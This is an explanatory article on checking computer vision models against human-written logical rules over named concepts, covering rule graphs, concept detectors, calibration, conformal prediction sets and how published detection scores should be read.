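# Checking Vision Models Against Logical Rules over Named Concepts

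## What it means for an image to break a rule

In rule checking, a program monitors a computer vision system by comparing its outputs for an image with rules that people have written about how such images should look. The system is usually a neural network that assigns each image a label, and other networks estimate whether the image has named properties, such as "red" or "octagon". Suppose a car's camera photographs a road sign. The classifier labels it "stop sign", while the other networks detect a blue octagon. One rule says that a stop sign is red and octagonal, so these outputs cannot all be correct if the sign is normal, and the program raises an alarm. Somebody may have painted the sign, the color network may have made a mistake, or the object may not be a stop sign at all. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, give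 blue stop signs as an example that many people would immediately reject. They criticize existing detectors for scoring an image by a network's internal activations, where there is no obvious place to put a fact like "stop signs are red".

*When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process from image to alarm. A concept is a property or object with a human-readable name that an image can have or lack. The concepts in the example are "stop sign", "red" and "octagon". For each concept, a concept detector (a network, or one output of a network) estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the concept is present in the image. This estimate is the concept probability. A rule is a logical formula over concepts that every acceptable image should satisfy. A compiler converts each rule into a rule graph, which has concepts at the bottom, logical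 operators such as "and" above them, and no loops. The program works up the graph from the concept probabilities, computing a value between 0 and 1 at each operator. The value at the top is the probability that the image satisfies the rule, and one minus that probability is the violation score. If there are several rules, the program merges their scores into one, raises the alarm when the result passes a threshold, and lists the rules with the highest scores as the explanation.

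### Propositions and operators

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. "This image contains a stop sign" is a proposition, and every concept yields one for every image. Operators build larger propositions out of smaller ones, and in the plain logic that rule checkers use, the truth of the larger one depends only on the truth of its parts. (There are other logics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* notes, in which necessity or possibility matters too.)

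"Not A" is true when A is false. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" when at least one is, including the case where both are. "A if and only if B" is true when A and B have the same truth value. The remaining operator, "A implies B", does most of the work in rule checking. Its "if" part is the antecedent and its "then" part the consequent. For the stop sign, the truth table looks like this:

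| Antecedent: the image shows a stop sign | Consequent: the image shows red and octagon | Rule: stop sign implies red and octagon |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The blue octagon belongs in the second row because "red and octagon" is false if either half is false. The last two rows surprise some readers. A photograph of a bicycle satisfies the stop-sign rule because it shows no stop sign, which logicians call vacuous truth. Ascárate and colleagues regard this as a strength for anomaly detection, since an implication is false only when the context is present and the expected feature is missing, so it never flags images outside that context. An "if and only if" would be the wrong operator here because it would also flag every red octagon that is not a stop sign, such as a red octagonal tabletop.

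A small set of implications can exclude many combinations of concepts. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier wrote rules that tie each of 43 types of German traffic sign to one color and one shape. Their detectors can produce 1,720 combinations of sign type, color and shape, and the rules permit 43 of them, or one in 40.

### Unusual images and images that break rules

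An input is out-of-specification if it breaks at least one stated rule, however common or rare the input is. Most research on monitoring vision models focuses instead on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are unlike the images the model trained on. Kirchheim and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which an input is OOD if its probability under the process that generated the data falls below some threshold. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) unites five neighboring fields, including anomaly and novelty detection, under the aim of finding samples from outside a given distribution.

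The second notion is arguably a special case of the first when the rules have no exceptions in the data. Kirchheim and colleagues come close to treating it as one. If we know in advance that some combination of concepts never occurs, then images with that combination have probability zero, so they are OOD by construction, and rejecting them can only help. In practice, this argument also requires detectors that do not err.

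The first requirement fails more often than one might expect. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The specification limits the aircraft's distance, approach angle, roll and so on. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, met those limits, so the researchers removed the rest before training. A network trained on the full set would have learned from more than 4,000 images outside its specification, and a detector of unusual inputs would have treated similar images as familiar. The limits concern the aircraft's position and attitude rather than visible concepts, but for such concepts too, neither the specified domain nor the training distribution need in principle contain the other.

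It helps to keep four situations apart.

An image can be unusual without breaking a rule. A stop sign in heavy glare, for example, is still red and octagonal. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles and measured a classifier's accuracy. At a moderate level of brightening, accuracy had fallen by about 13 percentage points but was still above 80%. Guérin and colleagues think there is no objective answer to whether those photographs are out-of-distribution, and they point out that a monitor that rejects all such images discards many correct predictions.

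An image can also look familiar and still break a rule. Ascárate and colleagues tested the rule "land vehicle implies bicycle and car" on Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. A picture of a lone parked car violates it. The picture is ordinary and the rule is arguably odd, which is why Ascárate and colleagues define an anomaly only relative to a supplied rule. The blue stop sign is a better-motivated example, and a statistical detector could easily miss it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's features did barely better than chance, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. A classifier that can identify signs by shape and lettering may likewise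 make little use of color.

An image can also break a rule because the classifier mislabeled it. Kirchheim and colleagues show a genuine traffic sign, partly hidden, that their classifier labeled "Keep Right" with 96% confidence. The shape and color detectors correctly found a yellow square, but a Keep Right sign is a blue circle, so the check rejected the image. The rejection is a false alarm about the sign, though it correctly flags the classifier's label as wrong. In their experiment with photographs of primates, the classifier had likewise mislabeled 46.8% of the normal images that the check rejected, compared with 18.6% of normal images overall. Errors can also hide a violation. One foreign image contained a blue circle, which the classifier labeled "Keep Left". Another detector, trained to recognize whether an image shows a traffic sign, wrongly accepted it, so the image passed every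 rule.

Finally, an image may have a fault that no rule covers. A stop sign with its word misspelled is still red and octagonal, so it satisfies the example rule. Kirchheim and colleagues had a similar case, an image that showed no traffic sign but that the detectors identified as a yellow square. The classifier labeled it "Priority Road" with 100% confidence, and since Priority Road signs are yellow squares, the image satisfied the color and shape rules. The system caught it only because the researchers had added a rule that every image must show a traffic sign.

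Researchers first separated rule violations from visible defects in factory inspection, with a dataset called MVTec LOCO. According to its publisher, the software company MVTec, it holds 3,644 images in five categories. Some show structural anomalies, such as scratches, dents and contamination, while others show logical anomalies, such as a permitted object in the wrong place or a missing required object. If each compartment in a box of pushpins should hold one pin, a second pin in a compartment is a logical anomaly even if both pins are flawless. The dataset is still the standard benchmark for logical anomalies, according to *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026).

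Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *EviRef* that focusing on local appearance can fail badly here. They used VID-AD, a newer dataset of the same scenes photographed against different backgrounds, in low light and out of focus. PatchCore, a well-known detector that compares image patches with stored normal ones, scored 50.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Their own method, which separately checks which components are present, how much area they occupy and how they are arranged, scored 92.1. It estimates the normal ranges from example images instead of using a written rule, which is the main difference between this tradition and the rule checking in the stop-sign example.

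### What the published scores measure

Published tests of rule checking define anomalies in two ways. The first kind of test takes them from other datasets. Kirchheim and colleagues treated German traffic signs as normal and five collections of unrelated pictures, such as textures and scenes, as anomalous. Kirchheim and Ortmeier did much the same with eight sources, including random noise. The second kind takes anomalies from the same dataset as the normal images. Ascárate and colleagues count a held-out image or video as anomalous if its annotated labels break at least one rule.

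Both groups report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1 (many papers multiply by 100). For example, 20 anomalous and 50 normal images form 1,000 pairs. If 18 of the anomalous images score above all 50 normal ones, another scores above 35, and the last scores above 10, then the anomalous image scores higher in 18 × 50 + 35 + 10 = 945 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.945.

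Papers set the threshold for FPR95 in two ways. If the threshold must flag 95% of the anomalous images, here 19 of 20, it also flags 15 of the 50 normal ones, and FPR95 is 30%. If it must accept at least 95% of the normal images, here 48 of 50, it also accepts 2 of the 20 anomalous ones, and FPR95 is 10%. Both calculations use the same scores, so an FPR95 value means little without its convention. Ascárate and colleagues describe theirs as the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, with violations as the positive class, which is the first convention.

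The two statistics can diverge sharply for rule checks. On traffic signs, a plain yes/no check by Kirchheim and colleagues reached an AUROC of 86 and an FPR95 of 100%. A yes/no check has only two possible scores. If a tie counts as half a win, then

AUROC = 1 − (m + f)/2,

where m is the share of anomalous images that pass and f the share of normal images that fail. An AUROC of 0.86 means that m and f add up to about 0.28. There is no threshold between "flag the violators" and "flag everything", so if the check catches fewer than 95% of the foreign images, the only way to reach 95% is to flag every image, normal ones included. The reported 100% is what one would expect under that convention.

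The similarity between this 86 and the mean AUROC of 0.899 that Ascárate and colleagues report for Open Images does not show that the methods perform about equally well, because one test targets foreign images and the other targets broken rules. A blue stop sign among the traffic-sign test images would count as normal when the target is foreign images, and a correct alarm about it would lower the score. When the target is broken rules, the detector should find that sign. A photograph of woven fabric counts as an anomaly in the foreign-image test whether or not it breaks a rule, and it never appears in the broken-rule test. The sign classifier still has to choose one of 43 sign types for the fabric, and the color and shape detectors have to choose as well, so the foreign-image test largely measures how often these forced choices clash. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set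 Recognition* (2024) criticizes OOD benchmarks more broadly for not specifying which kind of shift they are meant to capture.

The tests also differ in difficulty. On the traffic signs, the classifier's own confidence, with no rules at all, separated foreign images with an AUROC of 99, well above the yes/no check. This shows that pictures of textures are easy to distinguish from road signs, but not whether confidence can detect a broken rule, such as a blue stop sign. Scores for detecting broken rules also vary widely. A simple calculation that treats concepts as independent scored 0.9995 on rules about still images of colored shapes and 0.750 on rules about videos in which such shapes collide. Ascárate and colleagues compared their method only with other detectors that use the rules, so their results don't show how many of the same violations an ordinary OOD detector would have found.

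## Getting concept probabilities from an image and calibrating them

Suppose the photograph of the blue stop sign yields concept probabilities of 0.95 for "stop sign", 0.10 for "red" and 0.90 for "octagon". A simple rule checker uses only these numbers, so errors in them can cause a false alarm or hide a real violation. Researchers mainly obtain these probabilities by training detectors on images with labeled concepts, predicting concepts from the internal activations of an existing network, or comparing the image with text in a vision-language model.

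### Training detectors on labeled concepts

Ascárate and colleagues train one network for all concepts. An encoder converts the image into a list of numbers, its features. For each concept, a small output layer called a head then computes a single number from the features, the logit ℓ, and the sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.94 gives 0.95, and a logit of −2.20 gives 0.10. The logit is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the image has the concept. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p if the image has the concept and −log(1 − p) if it lacks it. For the concept "red" and an image of a red sign, an output of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and an output of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.3.

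Because every concept has its own sigmoid, the model can assign high probabilities to many concepts in the same image. Kirchheim and colleagues use a different kind of output for color and shape. Their color network outputs probabilities that sum to 1 across all the colors, and the program picks the most probable color. This works for road signs because each has one main color.

Labeling the concepts takes the most work. For road signs, Kirchheim and colleagues avoid most of it by deriving color and shape from the sign's type instead of labeling them image by image. The drawback is that every stop sign in the training set is labeled "red", so a color network could learn to recognize stop signs and answer "red" without checking their color. The other red signs in the data make that shortcut less useful.

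Detector quality varies widely, even within one dataset. On Open Images, Ascárate and colleagues' concept detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.948, but individual scores ranged from 0.990 for "car" to 0.791 for "land vehicle" and 0.639 for "vehicle". The rule "land vehicle implies bicycle and car" therefore relies on a weak detector for its antecedent. On VidOR, a collection of home videos with concepts such as "adult watches baby", the mean AUROC was 0.679. Accuracy was 97.6%, but this is weak evidence of detector quality because most of these relations are so rare that "absent" is nearly always the right answer.

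### Probes on a network that already exists

The trained network in a vision system often outputs few of the concepts in the rules. For example, a pedestrian detector outputs "person" but not "arm". Retraining the network would be expensive and would change the network that the engineers want to check. They can instead leave it unchanged and add a probe, a small model that uses the activations of one inner layer to estimate whether a concept is present.

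In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two object detectors. At every position in the image, each probe takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and applies a sigmoid, which produces a map of where that body part appears. The rule was that heads and limbs belong to a person, so if a probe finds an arm where the detector has found nobody, the detector has probably missed someone.

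These probes were rough. Schwalbe and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions as the shared area divided by the combined area. It ranged from 0.12 for wrists to 0.42 for eyes on the larger detector, and from 0.06 for ankles to 0.30 for eyes on the smaller one. The rule was still useful. On the smaller detector, one monitor setting caught at least 98% of the images with substantial missed regions, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct.

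### Similarity between images and text

Both of these approaches need labeled examples of every concept, but a vision-language model can work without them. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on captioned images so that an image and its caption receive similar lists of numbers. To test for "red", a program encodes the photograph and a phrase such as "a photo of a red object", then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Treated as vectors, the lists have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Clarity* (2026) uses such similarities instead of a trained sigmoid detector's outputs.

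A cosine similarity is not a probability, and there is no obvious value above which a concept counts as present. *CAFD* (2026) describes one workaround, which is to keep the ten concepts most similar to the image and ignore the actual values.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, build a whole specification language on comparisons. It has two basic statements:

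- A > B, which is true for an image if concept A is stronger in it than concept B.
- predict(c), which is true if the classifier's top label is c.

"Not", "and" and "or" combine predictions and concept comparisons into longer formulas, and can be used to define implication. One example from the paper is "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears". For the stop sign, one could write "predict(stop sign) implies red > blue and octagon > circle". The language can also express that an image has a concept, by requiring the concept to be stronger than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones. A classifier satisfies a formula over a set of images if the formula is true for every image in the set.

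The language does not specify how to measure a concept's strength. Mangal and colleagues encode several captions for each concept, average the results, and use the cosine similarity between this average and the encoded image. To analyze a separate classifier, they first translate its features into CLIP's by fitting a matrix M and a vector d so that Mz + d, where z is the classifier's feature vector, is as close as possible to CLIP's encoding of the same image. On test images, the fit explained about 79% of the variance. If the classifier's last layer is linear, all the conditions are linear too, and a standard solver can search a whole region of feature space for a violation in a few seconds.

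The translated features largely reflect what the classifier has computed, including its errors. In one case, the classifier labeled an airplane "ship" and the translated features also gave "ship", while CLIP correctly chose "plane". Concept strengths obtained this way may help explain a classifier's decision, but they are a poor independent check on it, as are those from probes.

To validate the strengths, Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. They called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 comparisons such as "wheels > wings". Nearly all held for a high share of the truck images, and the exceptions involved the attribute "text". Comparing two concepts cancels any shift that affects both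 equally, but it does not correct for CLIP giving one phrase systematically lower scores than another.

A model could also pass this validation by recognizing trucks, without detecting whether a particular truck's wheels are visible, because every comparison sets something typical of the class against something untypical. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP can detect if a concept is visible. It takes a concept that is typical of one class and absent from another, and compares CLIP's average scores for three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. On a dataset of birds, the averages were 15.58, 15.61 and 12.73. CLIP could tell the kinds of bird apart, but its score for a body part was no higher when the part was visible.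 Across repeated samples, the images without the concept scored higher than those with it 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The figure was 40% on photographs of everyday objects and on monuments.

This is about the worst kind of error for rule checking. If CLIP treats colors as it treats body parts, it will score a blue stop sign high for "red" because stop signs are usually red, and the rule check will miss the violation. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a partial remedy that splits the score into a contribution from the object and one from its surroundings. They tested only CLIP. Newer vision-language models may well do better, but a high score on general image benchmarks would not show that they do, because the test has to compare images of the same class with and without the concept.

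### Why detectors that share a network are risky

A rule check can detect a mistake only if the detectors' outputs conflict. Suppose a picture of woven fabric produces features like those of a stop sign. If all the heads use the same features, they are likely to output "stop sign", "red" and "octagon" together, and the fabric passes the check. Separate networks are less likely to make matching mistakes, so Kirchheim and colleagues gave each concept its own network. If the type network gave "stop sign" and the other networks gave a random one of the 40 combinations of color and shape, the fabric would pass only one time in 40, though real networks' outputs are not random.

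Kirchheim and Ortmeier later used German traffic signs to compare separate networks with a single encoder that had one linear head for each of sign type, color and shape. The table gives the AUROC, times 100, for separating traffic signs from unrelated images. "Weighted rules" means a Markov logic network, in which each rule has a learned weight, and "ensemble" means a confidence score that uses no rules.

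| Detector | Separate networks | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no rule check | 86.2 | 47.7 |
| Weighted rules | 86.2 | 53.6 |
| Ensemble | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Yes/no rule check + ensemble | 99.9 | 57.0 |
| Weighted rules + ensemble | 99.9 | 98.9 |

With a shared encoder, the yes/no check did slightly worse than guessing. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had predicted that correlated errors would lower performance, but they do not report the correlation, and the result of combining yes/no rules with the ensemble suggests that something else went wrong too. In the group's earlier paper, this combination gives an image the highest possible score if it breaks a rule and the ensemble's score otherwise. Correlated errors would let foreign images pass the rules, but those images would then receive the ensemble's score, which is nearly perfect, so the AUROC should have stayed close to 99.

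The AUROC fell to 57, which is possible only if the check also rejected many normal signs. Rejecting 10% of the normal signs can lower the AUROC by at most 10 points. Here it fell by 43 points, and the ensemble's own errors account for at most 1 of them, so the check must have rejected at least 42% of the normal signs. The heads therefore contradicted each other on ordinary traffic signs, perhaps because linear heads could not extract type, color and shape equally well from one set of features. The experiment is strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence about correlated errors in general. Ascárate and colleagues also use a shared encoder and score 0.9995 on still images of colored shapes, so sharing an encoder does not always ruin a rule check.

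If each concept has its own network, memory use grows with the number of concepts, but response time need not grow because the networks can run in parallel. However the detectors are built, adding more of them makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If eight detectors are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all eight are right on only 66% of images.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the images to which it assigns "red" with probability 0.95, about 95% should be red. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts test images into bins by their predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of images with the concept, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

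ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |actual share − average prediction|

Suppose a color network assigns "red" a probability of 0.95 on 100 images, of which 81 are red, and 0.10 on another 100, of which 25 are red. The predicted probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 0.14 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.145. The network is overconfident in both directions, since its high probability is too high and its low probability is too low.

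A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 5% of images contain a concept, a detector that always outputs 0.05 has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish images with the concept from images without it. The ECE also applies only to images like those in the test set. A "red" detector that actually recognizes sign types could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic signs and still assign a high probability of "red" to a blue stop sign.

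Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every logit by one number T, which engineers fit on held-out images by minimizing the cross-entropy. A T above 1 pulls all probabilities toward 0.5. With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. For the stop sign photograph:

| Concept | Probability | Logit | Logit / 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop sign | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
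| red | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| octagon | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

This would correct the overconfident color network almost exactly, since 81% and 25% are the frequencies in that example.

Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits. If one image has a higher probability of "red" than another before scaling, it still does afterward, so the AUROC of the "red" detector stays the same. But scaling can change the order of scores that combine several concepts. Suppose a program estimates the probability of "red and octagon" by multiplying the two probabilities, and that a second, blurry photograph has 0.35 for both. Before scaling, the blue stop sign scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the blurry image scores 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12. After scaling with T = 2, the blue sign scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 and the blurry image scores 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18. Calibration can therefore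 change which image looks more suspicious.

### Rare concepts need more than a temperature

Many concepts are rare, and a detector can achieve a low loss by answering "absent" almost every time. A common countermeasure, which Ascárate and colleagues include as an option, is to multiply the loss on images that have the concept by a weight w. This shifts the probabilities in a predictable way. Take a group of similar images of which a share q has the concept. If the detector outputs p for all of them, its average loss is

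−w·q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = w·q/(1 − q). The weight multiplies the odds by w, which adds log w to the logit. If 10% of the images have the concept and w = 9, the true odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and the detector outputs 0.5.

No temperature T can correct this, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0 divided by any T is still 0. The solution is to give each concept its own scale a and offset b, and to compute the probability from a·ℓ + b, where ℓ is the logit. In the example, a = 1 and b = −log 9 ≈ −2.2 restore the correct 10%. A single offset for all concepts would not be enough, because a rarer concept usually gets a larger weight and so needs a larger correction.

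Ascárate and colleagues' detector probabilities appear to be shifted upward in this way on CLEVRER, a dataset of videos in which simple shapes collide. The validation set had at least 4,837 videos, and a cube leaves the scene in 199 of them. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector was right 83% of the time, whereas always answering "absent" would have been right about 96% of the time. Even if the detector missed all 199 positive videos, it must have given a probability above 0.5 to more than 600 videos in which no cube leaves. Giving extra weight to rare positives would produce this pattern. The method's only recalibration is a single optional temperature, which cannot move any probability across 0.5.

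Schwalbe and colleagues measured the effect of such losses. The largest calibration gap in any bin averaged 0.15 for probes trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.88 for probes trained with a version that balanced the two classes. The researchers then calibrated the probes with a Bayesian method that accounts for uncertainty in the probes' weights, but this reduced the gap for the balanced loss only to 0.77, and they kept the ordinary loss.

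### How much calibration has mattered so far

Calibration has made little difference in the published tests. Kirchheim and colleagues applied temperature scaling to LogicOOD, their detector that combines the yes/no rule check with the networks' confidence. The AUROC stayed at 99.85 on traffic signs and fell from 92.2 to 91.7 on photographs of primates.

These results say little about rule checks that use the probabilities themselves, because temperature scaling cannot affect the rule check in LogicOOD at all. The check uses only the most probable type, color and shape, and dividing a network's logits by the same number leaves the largest one the largest. Only the confidence score for images that pass the rules can change. The same goes for yes/no concepts with a cutoff of 0.5. (An offset per concept is different. With b = −2.2, a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.23, and "present" turns into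 "absent".)

The body-part monitor is a better test because Schwalbe and colleagues computed its rule from the probabilities. They measured its AUROC for distinguishing images with substantial missed regions from other images. With one way of combining the probabilities, calibration raised the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696 on the smaller detector and left it at 0.632 on the larger one. They call the gains small but consistent. Their probes were already fairly well calibrated, so a detector whose probabilities are strongly shifted by class weights might gain more.

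### Sets of answers that agree with the rules

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents COCOCO, a method that outputs a set of possible labels and a set of possible concept combinations instead of relying on exact probabilities. The method makes sure that the two sets agree with the rules.

It builds on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels for each image instead of a single label. Given 99 images with known labels, the method computes −log p for each, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high value means that the network thought the correct label was unlikely. The 90th smallest value becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label whose −log probability is at or below the threshold. If the new image comes from the same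 source as the 99, the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the network is badly calibrated, although a poor network will produce large sets. The guarantee is an average over images, so the set can miss the correct label more often for particular kinds of image.

Concepts need an extra step because they must all be right at once. To allow a total error rate of β across k concepts, the basic version of COCOCO builds a set with error rate β/k for each concept and then forms all combinations across the sets.

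COCOCO then removes every concept combination that leads to no label in the label set, and every label that no remaining combination supports. Suppose the label set is {stop sign, Keep Right} and the concept set is {red octagon, blue octagon}. COCOCO removes "blue octagon" because no sign is a blue octagon, and "Keep Right" because it requires a blue circle, which is not in the concept set. "Stop sign" and "red octagon" remain. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such pass is enough and removes no more than consistency requires.

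If α is the allowed error rate for labels and β the rate for concepts, each final set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α − β, or 80% when both are 0.1. The two rates add up because an error in either set can remove the correct answer from the other. The proof assumes that the rules always lead from the correct concepts to the correct label and back, and the guarantee weakens when they do so less reliably. In the version of RIVAL-10 that Bortolotti and colleagues used, dogs and horses have the same attributes, as do cars and trucks, so the rules identify the right label only 80% of the time. This lowers the guarantee for labels to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%, although the measured coverage was 89%.

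The table compares COCOCO with an earlier method that revises only the label set. Both allow error rates of 0.1. "Coverage" is the share of test cases in which the set contains the correct concept combination.

| Dataset | Earlier method: average size | Coverage | COCOCO: average size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 | 91% | 2.9 | 83% |
| RIVAL-10 | 6.3 | 92% | 5.9 | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 90% | 53.5 | 83% |
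| Pairs of digits | 100 | 100% | 12.1 | 90% |

The network's single best guess was the correct combination for only 47% of the chest X-rays. COCOCO's sets are smaller and always agree with the rules, but their coverage is 7 to 10 percentage points lower. A user can also limit the set size instead of fixing the error rate. On the chest X-rays, sets of at most two labels contained the correct label 91% of the time, and sets of at most five concept combinations contained the correct combination 89% of the time. On the restaurant reviews, a set of 53 combinations would be too large to help much.

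A more basic limitation for detecting broken rules is that the method treats the rules as true and discards answers that violate them. In the stop-sign example, it deleted "blue octagon", which would have been the correct description of a painted sign. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images and obey the rules, so it doesn't cover that sign either. If the sets had been {stop sign} and {blue octagon}, nothing would have remained, and a program could treat an empty result as an alarm. Bortolotti and colleagues evaluate coverage, size and consistency, so how well such an alarm would work is an open question.

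## Writing rules and compiling them into graphs of operators

A sentence such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal" must be converted into a data structure before a program can evaluate it. This conversion is mechanical, but finding rules worth converting is harder. In the published experiments, several rules are false for most of the images they apply to.

### From a sentence to a graph

Somebody first writes the sentence as a formula, "stop sign implies (red and octagon)", and a compiler then builds the graph. In the format that Ascárate and colleagues use, a leaf stores the number of its concept. An operator node stores a code: 1 for "if and only if", 2 for "implies", 3 for "and", and 4 for "or". If stop sign, red and octagon are concepts 1, 2 and 3, the rule becomes five nodes:

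| Node | Type | Stored number | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | leaf | concept 1 (stop sign) | none |
| b | leaf | concept 2 (red) | none |
| c | leaf | concept 3 (octagon) | none |
| d | operator | code 3 (and) | b and c |
| e | operator | code 2 (implies) | a in position 0, d in position 1 |

In the rule's graph, "red" and "octagon" are at the bottom, and both connect to an "and" node above them. That node and "stop sign" both connect to an "implies" node at the top. This top node is the root, and its value is the truth value of the whole rule.

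Each edge can carry a negation flag. A flag of +1 passes the lower node's value on unchanged, and −1 flips it, so the format needs no separate "not" node. For example, "a stop sign is not blue" is an implication with a −1 on the edge from "blue". The edges into an "implies" node also carry a position, because "stop sign implies red" and "red implies stop sign" are different rules. Order makes no difference for the other three operators.

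One rule can have several graphs. As Kirchheim and Ortmeier note, implication and negation can express every formula in this logic. "Red and octagon" is the negation of "red implies not octagon", so the stop-sign rule can also be written as a graph with two "implies" nodes and two negation flags. This graph gives the same truth values but is harder to read.

Rules often share parts. Suppose a second rule is "red and octagon implies the word STOP". In a tree, every node feeds at most one node above it, so the program would need two copies of "red and octagon". In a directed acyclic graph, one copy can feed both rules. Ascárate and colleagues keep a separate graph for each rule, but when two graphs contain the same subformula, they reuse the operator already trained for it. They sort the inputs of "and", "or" and "if and only if" before comparing, so "octagon and red" matches "red and octagon".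 They compare only the form of the formulas, so the version with two implications would not match even though it means the same thing.

### Evaluating the graph

A program evaluates the nodes in topological order, with every node coming after its inputs. For the stop-sign rule, one such order is a, b, c, d, e. The blue stop sign had concept probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the leaves a, b and c become true, false and true. Node d is false because "red" is false. Node e, the root, then has a true antecedent and a false consequent, so it is false and the image breaks the rule.

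Ascárate and colleagues run this same evaluation on the human labels of each training image to get the correct truth value for every operator node as well as the root. They use those values as targets when training operators.

By default, the published algorithm counts an "implies" node as true unless it has exactly two inputs, and counts an "and" node with no inputs as true. If a compiler bug dropped one edge of an implication, the rule would never raise an alarm, and nothing in the output would look wrong. Testing each compiled rule on a few hand-made cases, including at least one that should break it, would expose such a bug.

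A program can evaluate many images at once by storing each concept as a column of zeros and ones with one entry per image. Let s, r and o be the columns for stop sign, red and octagon. Then

rule = 1 − s + s·r·o

computes the rule for every image in the batch. For a blue stop sign, a normal stop sign and a bicycle, s = (1, 1, 0), r = (0, 1, 0) and o = (1, 1, 0), and the result is (0, 1, 1). Kirchheim and Ortmeier wrote a compiler that turns a line of text such as "class=stop_sign -> color=red and shape=octagon" into operations of this kind in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Checking all 43 traffic-sign rules took several extra milliseconds per batch on a data-center graphics card. Above 128 images per batch, the networks accounted for nearly all of the running time.

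A table of permitted combinations would also work when there are few concepts. The table for the traffic signs needs only 1,720 entries. But the number of combinations doubles with every yes/no concept, and Kirchheim and colleagues prove that listing the permitted ones is #P-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known.

Exact evaluation needs only the operator graph. Computing exact probabilities can take more work when a concept occurs several times in a formula, so some systems compile rules further, into circuits of additions and multiplications. *KLay* (2024) presents a library that runs such circuits in PyTorch and a similar package. On large circuits compiled from random formulas, its GPU version was more than ten times as fast as the alternatives. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes a rule language that compiles to related circuits and lets the user switch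 between fuzzy and probabilistic logic without changing the rule.

### Regulations, taxonomies and common knowledge

The traffic-sign rules come from German law, which fixes the shape and color of each sign. The classifier outputs exactly one of 43 sign types for each image, so one rule has a true antecedent and the other 42 are vacuously true. The rules therefore permit 43 combinations, one per sign type. Kirchheim and colleagues also wrote rules for 33 kinds of fruit, such as "a banana is yellow". These have the same form but no legal basis, and they have exceptions, such as unripe bananas, which are green.

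A taxonomy can supply rules without anyone writing them one by one. Kirchheim and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy of kinds, for their primate photographs. Every link becomes an implication, such as "gibbon implies lesser ape" and "lesser ape implies ape". Concepts at the same level exclude each other, as in "ape implies not monkey". Without these exclusions, the rules would allow a gibbon to be both an ape and a monkey. The system has one classifier for 16 species or groups and seven yes/no detectors for the levels above, which gives 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 combinations, of which the rules permit 16.

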